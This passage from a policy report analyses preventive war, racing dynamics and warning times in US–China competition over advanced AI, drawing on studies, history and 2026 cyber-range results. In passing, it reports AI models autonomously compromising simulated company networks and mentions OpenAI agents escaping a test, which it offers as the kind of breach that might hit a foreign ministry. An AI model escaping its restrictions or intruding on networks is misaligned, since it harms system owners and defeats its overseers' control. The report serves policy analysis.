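Uncertainty increases the danger. Suppose the declining state doesn't know whether its rival's chance will rise to 0.5 or 0.9. It will attack if it puts the probability of the larger jump above one in three. A government could therefore start a war over a breakthrough that it thinks probably won't happen. In his essay for the collection, Karl Mueller accordingly advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the US government has little influence over this compared with companies that want to impress investors.

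Two kinds of preparation may cost the same and use the same AI but have opposite effects on the incentive to attack in this calculation. If China is about to make the jump and the United States is the declining state, American defences that hold China's future chance to 0.5 instead of 0.9 remove Washington's reason to attack. If the United States is the rising state, a crash programme that lifts its own future chance from 0.5 to 0.9 gives Beijing a reason to attack. Sabotage under MAIM would also lower a rival's future chance, but it is the kind of attack that defences could make unnecessary.

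A counter-capability has this calming effect only if it cancels a gain the rival has not yet made. If it takes away something the rival can already do, such as retaliate with nuclear missiles, the rival becomes the declining state.

The model leaves out a lot by treating each government as one person who knows the odds, and war as all or nothing. Real attacks on AI projects could be covert and limited, which would reduce the attacker's losses but also make the attacks less decisive. Stopping a whole national effort would take an enormous attack, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* expresses doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

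The model also gives no general safe speed. With four periods, a rise of 0.2 per period is enough to cause an immediate attack, because the declining state is fighting for a longer future, but a rise of slightly less than 0.1 per period is not. The result also depends heavily on the cost of war, *c*. In the two-period example, the declining state never attacks if *c* is above 0.4, however large the coming jump, and *c* would be far higher than that for a nuclear war.

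### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear-armed rivals therefore have little reason for preventive war unless the jump would take away their ability to retaliate. Fearon thinks a jump is very unlikely to do that. To escape retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. That would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The opponent could make it harder with decoys, random movements and command systems disconnected from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by sea. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with that of the United States but is too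 dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. He concludes that getting AGI first would bring too little military advantage to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario that would test his confidence. By 2030, AI makes research into undersea sensing ten times faster. A decade of work would then bring a century's worth of progress, possibly before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had first gone on patrol. One possible countermeasure Fearon mentions is to put such submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. He accepts that new basing plans and other efforts to restore deterrence would take time and could bring dangers of their own.

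Fearon makes a strong case that no leader could be confident of disarming a well-prepared nuclear power. But a leader who feared that a rival was about to gain that ability might still act. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. A state that already had AGI might also attack to keep its monopoly. Burdette and Demelash consider both motives, securing the advantages of AGI and denying them to others, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

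Mueller does not expect such wars to be common. States have often quarrelled over the past 80 years but rarely fought each other, and leaders usually avoid large risks they recognise. China might also prefer to let American companies do the expensive exploration, then copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, it would want spies inside American laboratories and have little interest in wrecking them.

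If beliefs matter this much, rapid progress might be safer than slow progress, as Kreps argues. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when governments guess at one another's abilities. Faster development would shorten that period, provided rivals could follow it through published test results and the amount of computing in use. Reducing uncertainty would help a government that wrongly expected a rival's breakthrough. But if the breakthrough were real, better information would confirm the government's fears, and faster progress would give it less time to negotiate.

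Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, doubts that a race would produce the careful, visible development Kreps wants. He notes that in 2023 some companies held new models back for many months, but by 2025 companies typically described outside testing that lasted days or weeks. He attributes the change partly to better safety procedures and partly to competition. His evidence concerns companies, but governments in a hurry would have similar reasons to skip tests and keep progress secret.

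### The race as a game

The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a more exact account of when states would hurry. It models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *k* to reflect dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

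Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the other country does, if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *k*. Abraham and colleagues don't put numbers on these quantities, so the table uses invented ones: 100 for first place, 20 for second, and a 30 percent chance of winning for a country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates.

| Choices | Country's expected payoff if *k* = 10 | If *k* = 30 |
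|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| It is cautious and its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

At the lower cost, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 each instead of the 60 they would get if both were cautious. At the higher cost, a country that trusts its rival to be cautious does better by being cautious too, but one that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating, which gets it 30 instead of 14. Two governments that both fear a disaster can therefore still accelerate if neither trusts the other to be cautious.

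How much verification helps depends on the size of the shared danger. When the danger is large, proof that a rival is being cautious is enough to make caution worthwhile. When it is small, a government is tempted to cheat even with that proof, so restraint has to come from repeated dealings in which each side can punish cheating later. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation in the repeated game is easier if AGI seems far away and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. Cooperation will therefore be hardest to arrange when governments think AGI is near.

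The study is about racing for AGI, and not every counter-capability involves racing. Some might even reduce the pressure to race by making it less frightening to come second. If good defences raised the value of coming second from 20 to 60 in the example, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 16 to 8. That is less than even the lower cost, so the prisoner's dilemma would disappear.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real countries may have different payoffs, information and opinions of the risk. A follower might also gain more than the leader, for instance by copying its technology. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) uses different games and reaches a more pessimistic result. In the first game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would give them the highest economic growth. Adding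 decisive weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes shared dangers that accumulate over time.

Repetition helps in one study and hurts in the other. Such results depend heavily on which choices the analyst gives the players, so they are more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for predicting what the United States and China would do.

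### Two buildups and their results

The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is the standard example of a buildup that provoked its target. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz began building a German battle fleet with the navy laws of 1898 and 1900. He thought a fleet large enough to cripple the Royal Navy, even without matching it, would make Britain more accommodating. But Britain depended on imported food and sea trade, so it saw a battle fleet across the North Sea as a threat.

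Tirpitz understood that a buildup could provoke a preventive attack. He expected Germany to pass through a "danger zone" in which its fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to fight. Jonathan Steinberg's *The Copenhagen Complex* (1966) describes German fears that Britain would strike without warning, as it had in 1807, when it seized the Danish fleet. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, did suggest a similar attack to King Edward VII, who dismissed the idea.

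Britain responded to Germany's naval buildup by building more ships. Its *Dreadnought* of 1906 made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, which gave Germany a chance to catch up. Germany increased its building rate in 1908, and a public scare the next year led Parliament to pay for eight large warships at once. Britain also settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia. Paul Kennedy's history *The Rise of the Anglo-German Antagonism* (1980) attributes much of the hostility between the two countries to the German fleet. By 1912 Germany was putting its army first, and the ships had brought it neither safety nor influence.

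The Anglo-German naval race supports the warning that a buildup provokes rivals, but it also shows how a declining state can avoid preventive war. Battleships took years to build, so Britain had time to watch the German yards and respond. A rival can see less of frontier AI development and may have less time to respond. The naval race had eased before 1914, so it did not lead directly to war. By then German generals were more worried about Russia, which was due to finish rearming by about 1917, and some wanted to fight before it did. Historians still disagree about how much this fear influenced the decision for war.

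Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) turned out differently. In March 1983 Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, partly based in space. He presented it as purely defensive, but Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, called it an attempt to disarm his country. His fear had some logic, because an imperfect shield that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike.

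At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev failed to agree on deep nuclear cuts because Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory. But the Soviet Union neither attacked nor built a matching shield. Pavel Podvig, who studied the Soviet archives for *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), found that the defence industry used SDI to promote its own projects, while planners favoured cheaper countermeasures. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped requiring limits on SDI as a condition for a deal and signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles.

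Reagan's admirers say SDI helped push Moscow into the deal. Sceptics give more credit to Gorbachev's reforms and to Soviet scientists, who told him that decoys and extra warheads could defeat the shield. Either way, the Soviet Union could respond calmly because the shield was many years away and cheap to overcome. A counter-capability that worked quickly and could not be overcome cheaply would be more alarming.

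Some of the reaction to missile defence came much later. In 2002 the United States left the treaty limiting such defences. Fearon thinks the withdrawal and American missile defence contributed to Russia's decision to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop.

The Cold War also shows that rivals can sometimes learn to tell similar weapons apart. Inspectors used neutron measurements to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Nobody has an equivalent measurement for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the paper that describes these inspections, adds that the superpowers turned to arms control only after their competition had become dangerously unstable. That process took decades, and AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

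### How American programmes look from China

Outsiders can see what Chinese officials say about American programmes, but not how these programmes influence secret decisions. In May 2025, China's foreign ministry criticised Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, as strongly offensive and likely to start an arms race in space. That July, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Both statements fit a security dilemma, but a government with aggressive plans would also have reason to make them.

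Older research on the Chinese armed forces is more useful. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that Chinese military thinkers closely followed the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon effort to regain its technological edge. They feared falling further behind but also saw AI as a chance to overtake the United States. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) reported that Chinese officials worried about an AI arms race, but that most of the leadership considered military AI inevitable and pursued it anyway. American programmes probably encouraged China's, but American restraint alone would not have stopped China's programmes. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that talk of an "AI arms race" adds risks of its own.

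Shaping measures can also provoke rivals. American export controls on chips are meant to slow China's progress, which may reassure Washington, but from Beijing's perspective they widen the American lead and make China the declining state. The controls may also make a war over Taiwan less damaging to China, which has less to lose from the destruction of Taiwanese chip factories if it cannot buy their best products.

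China has responded with economic measures of its own. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on rare earth exports, though it soon suspended them for a year. In September 2026 the two governments were still discussing American worries about shortages of these minerals, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested handling chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere of the AI talks.

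Brundage proposes letting countries and companies get advanced chips if they accept agreed safety standards and audits. This would give China a way to end the restrictions, so it should look less like permanent containment. But he also suggests equipment that exporters could switch off remotely after a violation. Chinese officials would understandably hesitate to build an economy on chips that a rival could disable.

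Closed test sites create a different suspicion. The NSA, which leads the classified testing channel, also breaks into foreign networks. A Chinese analyst may learn that the agency gets powerful hacking models a month before release, but not whether its staff use them to fix flaws in American hospitals' software or to prepare attacks. Tests by CAISI, a civilian body, are easier to explain, especially if it publishes its methods and general results. American agencies could also send fixes for widely used software to everyone who runs it, including Chinese companies. They could not publish everything, because details of unfixed flaws would help attackers, so some suspicion will remain even if the testing is entirely defensive.

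### The danger of looking weak

Advocates of deterrence reply that restraint can be just as dangerous. A rival that sees unprotected power stations and slow-moving armed forces may attack because success looks easy. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis distinguished frightened states, which concessions can calm, from ambitious ones, which concessions encourage. A government often cannot tell which kind it faces.

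Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor combines the two dangers. In July 1940, Congress approved an expansion of the American navy by about 70 percent. Most of the new ships would take years to arrive, and Japan could not match them. In the summer of 1941, the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off most of Japan's oil. The American buildup and the embargo gave Japan a reason to fight soon, and it had an opportunity because the American fleet was vulnerable in 1941. Mueller cites Japan's decision as an example of strategic desperation, and says Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected a decisive loss in the AGI race.

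The riskiest course is therefore to announce a major buildup while still weak. A government that wants a crash programme in AI should first close the gaps an attacker could exploit today, or at least do so at the same time. A good place to start is repairing utilities and hospitals, which does little to alarm rivals.

Mueller similarly argues that most ways of protecting the AI industry give a country little offensive power, and that many resilience measures threaten nobody. He considers the ability to trace covert attacks to their source clearly desirable. An attacker can still choose whichever weak points remain, and secure data centres may still alarm a rival. But these measures provoke rivals less than a race for dominance would, and they leave attackers fewer openings than restraint alone.

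### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Talks between the United States and China have advanced slowly since 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, both governments said they would begin a dialogue on AI. TAG24 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two countries would set up a "protocol", partly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

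At a second summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular exchanges about risks and benefits and to create a separate channel for AI incidents. The White House named the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not clearly adopt it. The next exchange was due by November, but the White House gave no date for opening the channel. InfoCom notes that the White House also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share.

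*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun. He said the two countries were still setting up the incident channel, and he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange could help each side recognise the other's test programme, but only if they share more than general principles.

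The channel would be most useful after an accident that looked like an attack. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might assume that Washington had ordered it. A quick warning could prevent retaliation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely reason to use the channel. He points out that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report such incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling the other side. This form of crisis control therefore requires incident reporting, which is a domestic shaping measure.

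A government that had launched a deliberate attack might also lie and call it an accident to delay the response, so the recipient of a warning would need its own evidence. Messages through the channel cannot solve the commitment problem either, because neither government can convincingly promise how it would use a large AI advantage in a few years' time.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be about as much as relations now allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep competing. The talks also depend on wider relations. Mint reports that the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November, so they will have to renegotiate it in January 2027, perhaps before either has used the incident channel to send a warning.

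## How sudden a jump could be and how much warning it would give

A breakthrough is most likely to provoke a preventive attack when power shifts faster than rivals can negotiate. Speed also determines whether a defence, a law or a team of testers will be ready in time. The evidence on speed is mixed. British government testers have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI's hacking ability would grow, but a broad index of AI capability has risen at a fairly steady rate. Runaway progress has apparently not begun, though that judgement rests on rough estimates.

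### Hacking ability

UK AISI tracks hacking ability with tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and timed real experts on more than a third of the tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

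In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would make the tasks models can complete nearly three times as long, and the second nearly six times. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then came out well above both trends. The institute could not tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

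These two models also reached the limit of what the tasks could measure. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. UK AISI caps the amount of text a model may process on each task so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap makes the models look weaker than they are, while the small number of long tasks could bias the result either way. The earlier trend is more reliable, because leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI on software tasks, imply 4.2 months.

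UK AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. An updated version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10, and was also the first model to solve a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that tests a model only once can therefore miss a large improvement in a later version.

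The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with automated defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both tested their own hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

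UK AISI had raised its forecasts throughout 2026, but progress was still faster than predicted, according to a Romanian news report (CursDeGuvernare, *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said officials had not expected any model to pass the test until 2027 (Metro Libre, *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*).

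A change from never succeeding to always succeeding can exaggerate how much a model has improved. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the attack about 1 percent of the time. If its success rate at each step rises to 99 percent, it will complete the attack about 82 percent of the time. Steady improvement at individual steps can therefore produce a sudden jump in completed attacks. A hospital would still face a sudden increase in danger, because only a completed attack does the damage.

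Zero Energy also differed from a real target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models more access than intended. The network also had no cloud services, which most companies use. Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

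### Progress across many fields

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its September 2026 figures, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 to 167 between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. GPT-6 Astra therefore stayed near the trend on the general index, although it solved a hacking test that officials had expected to remain unsolved until 2027.

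The two findings are compatible. A general index averages many skills, so a large gain in one can barely show among ordinary gains in the rest. A steady rise on this index also represents fast growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch's data that multiplying training computation by ten adds about 15 points. A normal year's rise therefore corresponds to roughly a tenfold increase in computation, although part of the gain comes from better methods.

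The index is good evidence that AI as a whole had not suddenly accelerated by September, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular dangerous skill will jump. Officials who want to know about AI's skill at hacking or working with pathogens need to measure those skills separately.

### Whether progress could run away

If automated AI R&D sped itself up enough, the general trend would break too. Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating with no increase in human researchers or computing power. Having AI do all the research would not guarantee this, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

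Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- the improvement in algorithms that comes from more research effort, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, which they put at about 1;
- the increase in research effort that comes from one more point of AI capability on Epoch's index, which nobody has measured well;
- the rise in the index that comes from better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5.

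Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. For that to happen, each extra point on the index must increase research effort by about 15 percent.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little proven benefit. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, well below the threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider even fourfold an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 percent a point.

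But an average can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the return on those points would have been about 19 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them call the calibration very loose in a note published by METR (2026). Their result is reasonable evidence that such an acceleration has not started, but weak evidence about how soon it could start.

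*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what could happen after AI had taken over all AI research. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. The 22 contributors, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, agree that the threshold has not yet been reached but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

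One calculation starts from historical estimates of how research effort improves AI software. At first, software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling gives the automated researchers more capacity, so the next one takes only 76 percent as long. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

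On the same assumptions, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast after six months and 2.7 times as fast after a year, but it would reach ten times only five months later. A government that waited until the acceleration was unmistakable would have used up most of its time to prepare.

The 17-month estimate is fragile. It holds only if the returns to research effort are large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The central historical estimates for three areas of AI research meet this condition, but for two of them the uncertainty range includes values at which progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues' calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Training runs can take three months or more, and a faster researcher still has to wait for the results. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding computing power and agents to a problem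 brings more waste and repetition, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive.

Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow fields where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as software and mathematics. Hacking results are also fairly easy to check, because an attacker usually knows at once whether an exploit has worked. If they are right, the first stage of runaway progress might look much like the cyber results of 2026, and officials could mistake it for another jump in a single field.

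### The timing rule

A preparation helps only if its lead time (*L*) is no longer than its head start (*H*) plus the warning time (*W*), or *L* ≤ *H* + *W*. The head start is the time between the decision to build the preparation and the first reliable sign of the threat.

The table applies the rule to four preparations. One month is about how much warning American agencies get when a company gives them a model 30 days before release. Five months applies when an attacker has to wait for a freely downloadable model, because it is the middle of the range by which such models trail the best ones in hacking.

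| Preparation | Lead time | Head start needed with one month's warning | With five months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a test range like Zero Energy | 5 months | 4 months | None |
| The Pentagon's framework for assessing AI models | About 17 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| A counter that takes two years to field | 24 months | 23 months | 19 months |
| GCHQ's AI-powered national cyber defence | Perhaps 5 years | 59 months | 55 months |

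ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* gives the last estimate. GCHQ is the British intelligence agency responsible for electronic spying and cybersecurity. None of the four could be ready within a month if started at the first sign.

A preparation can also be ready on time but out of date. Suppose a military specifies a counter today and fields it in 24 months. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 8 months, it will double three times in that period, and the counter will face systems that handle tasks 8 times as long. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the tasks will be about 34 times as long (2^(24/4.7)). If AI today can handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, the counter would face systems that handle tasks of about two hours in the first case and nine hours in the second.

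A 34-fold increase in task length doesn't make an attack 34 times as damaging, and UK AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast. But the designers would have to choose a specification without knowing which rate was correct or whether the faster results since February would continue.

One solution is to build counter-capabilities that are easy to update. If a defence system can adopt a new model within a month, the tasks AI can complete will be only about 16 percent longer than those the system's operators last planned for, even at the faster rate. Governments should ask suppliers how quickly they can replace the AI inside a system, as well as when they will deliver the first version. Some defences depend much less on the attacker's skill. Removing unnecessary systems from the internet gives every attacker fewer ways in, and offline backups remain useful however the attacker got in.

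### Lead times in law, hiring and trust

The rule is just as strict for shaping measures, although most of them need little equipment. The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until two years later. Once a dangerous model exists, neither Congress nor the EU could count on passing a new law within the one to five months used in the table.

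A law with a trigger shortens this delay because legislators do the slow part in advance. Suppose such a law took effect when AI could complete hacking tasks ten times as long as those it can complete today. At the slower doubling rate, that would happen in about 27 months. At the faster rate, it would happen in about 16 months, slightly before the Pentagon's framework would be ready if the department began it today.

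Hiring takes time even when money is available, and a new team also needs experience. UK AISI has measured AI's hacking abilities for more than three years, so it had results from earlier models and could recognise that Mythos Preview departed from the trend. Staff hired after April could have tested Mythos Preview, but they would have had to reconstruct those earlier results before they could compare it with the trend.

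Their tests also need replacing or improving, because new models will soon all pass tests that stay the same. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first models to finish it did so on every attempt. The range still showed a large difference between the old and new models, but UK AISI can't use it to measure how much stronger the next model is unless it adds human defenders or makes the network harder.

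Of all the preparations that take time, building trust is the one that money speeds up least. A company that gives testers an unreleased model without safeguards has to believe they will protect it and won't pass its secrets to competitors. Trust between rival governments takes even longer to build. Washington and Beijing agreed to create an AI incident channel, but weeks later, in November, they still could not have relied on it.

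Shaping measures therefore need at least as much lead time as many counter-capabilities, though a trusted test team or a power to inspect models can outlast the threat that prompted it.

### Warning from a domestic laboratory

A government can learn about a jump at home from model tests, accident reports, and figures on how companies do research. The research figures would give the earliest warning of runaway progress. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report the share of research contributions that come from AI, how fast algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between people, experiments, and running AI systems that do research. The spending figures would also help settle the disagreement over whether progress can feed on itself.

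Some companies already publish figures on how much they use AI in their own research and development. Anthropic reported that the share of this work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months. Outsiders could hardly have detected either change without these reports, but the companies decide what to measure and publish.

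If a company uses an unreleased model internally for three months before government testers see it, the government loses three months of warning. During that time, a foreign spy could steal the model, or the model could escape its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Either could cause harm before the government had any sign of the danger.

Runaway progress would make the loss much worse. If research went ten times as fast, three months of unseen internal use would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. Even a prompt 30-day review would allow as much progress as ten months do now, so the company might have a much better model by the time the testers finished.

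Governments can recover some of this time by testing models before companies use them internally, or by placing evaluators inside the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider both. On-site evaluators would see a new model at about the same time as the company's researchers, but they would need authority to report their findings without the company's permission. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that fully autonomous self-improvement could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for", which is a strong reason to establish that authority before the first alarming result.

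### Warning from a foreign laboratory

Satellite images and chip sales may show years ahead that a rival is gaining the capacity for a large project, but not what its AI can do. They would be least helpful if progress came from better software, because the rival could run the new methods on chips it already had.

Models that foreign laboratories publish give more direct evidence. UK AISI tests open-weight models, and many of the best are Chinese. In most of its 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking. Haigh, quoted by Help Net Security, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so with that lag, comparable open models would arrive between January and March 2027.

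This method works well for predicting when an ability will spread to criminals and smaller states, but it is much weaker as a warning that a rival has pulled ahead. A published model shows the least that its maker can do, and the maker may be using something far better internally. UK AISI also cautions that the recent lag doesn't show whether open models will match jumps as large as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A laboratory that achieved runaway progress would have strong reasons to stop publishing. Foreign analysts might notice, but a decision to stop for ordinary commercial reasons would look the same.

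Spies could fill the gap if they had sources among the researchers or access to the laboratory's computers. Even good sources might disagree, because the researchers might not know whether an acceleration would last. A government that waited for them to agree might wait too long. It is safest to assume that a jump abroad would come with almost no warning, so preparations would help only if they were already working.

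### Which strategy suits which speed

If progress stayed near the trend of Epoch's index, governments would have reason to put shaping measures first. Legislatures could finish passing laws, test teams could learn from several generations of models, and inspectors might get working verification tools. Governments could also wait to develop many specific counter-capabilities until they had seen the threat. Mazarr's strategy of mutual restraint and resilience would also be strongest in this case, because neither side would have to fear a decisive loss within a few months.

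If AI capability jumps repeatedly in single fields, as it has in hacking, the better preparations would be resilience and defensive counters that operators can update quickly. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Early testing would still be essential because it gives defenders a head start. But a long programme to counter one predicted weapon would be a poor choice, because its designers would probably misjudge what the weapon would be, how powerful it would be or when it would arrive.

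MAIM-type counter-capabilities would be most likely to work if runaway progress took a year or more. Rivals might see a recursion under way and have time to threaten it before it succeeded. But they would need excellent intelligence, and the acceleration might become obvious only in the last few months. A year would also be long enough for governments to use existing conditional laws and inspection powers, but probably not to create new ones.

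If runaway progress took only weeks, governments would have little time for sabotage, negotiation or legislation. They would depend on whatever was already in place, such as limits agreed beforehand, evaluators with the authority to stop a training run, and armed forces and power grids that could withstand an attack. MIRI's case for halting early is strongest in this scenario, because governments couldn't count on finishing any response they began after the first sign of runaway progress.

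## What exercises and the incidents of 2026 show governments to lack

In crisis exercises, players respond to a sudden jump in AI capability with whatever their government already has, and the exercises record what they wish had been prepared. Players asked mostly for better information, ready plans and infrastructure that keeps working, and the incidents of 2026 support much of that list. But no rival state caused any of those incidents, so they are weaker evidence about the attacks that counter-capabilities are supposed to defeat.

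### How RAND runs its games

RAND has run the largest series of these exercises. Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in an early overview, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now claims hundreds. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

A session lasts two hours. Usually 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. In the first turn, the players read intelligence reports and news, question an expert and recommend a response. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they have to reconsider their response.

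A notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several sessions and list the capabilities and "playbooks" (prepared response plans) that players requested or that the analysts inferred they needed.

### Fear of a lasting Chinese lead

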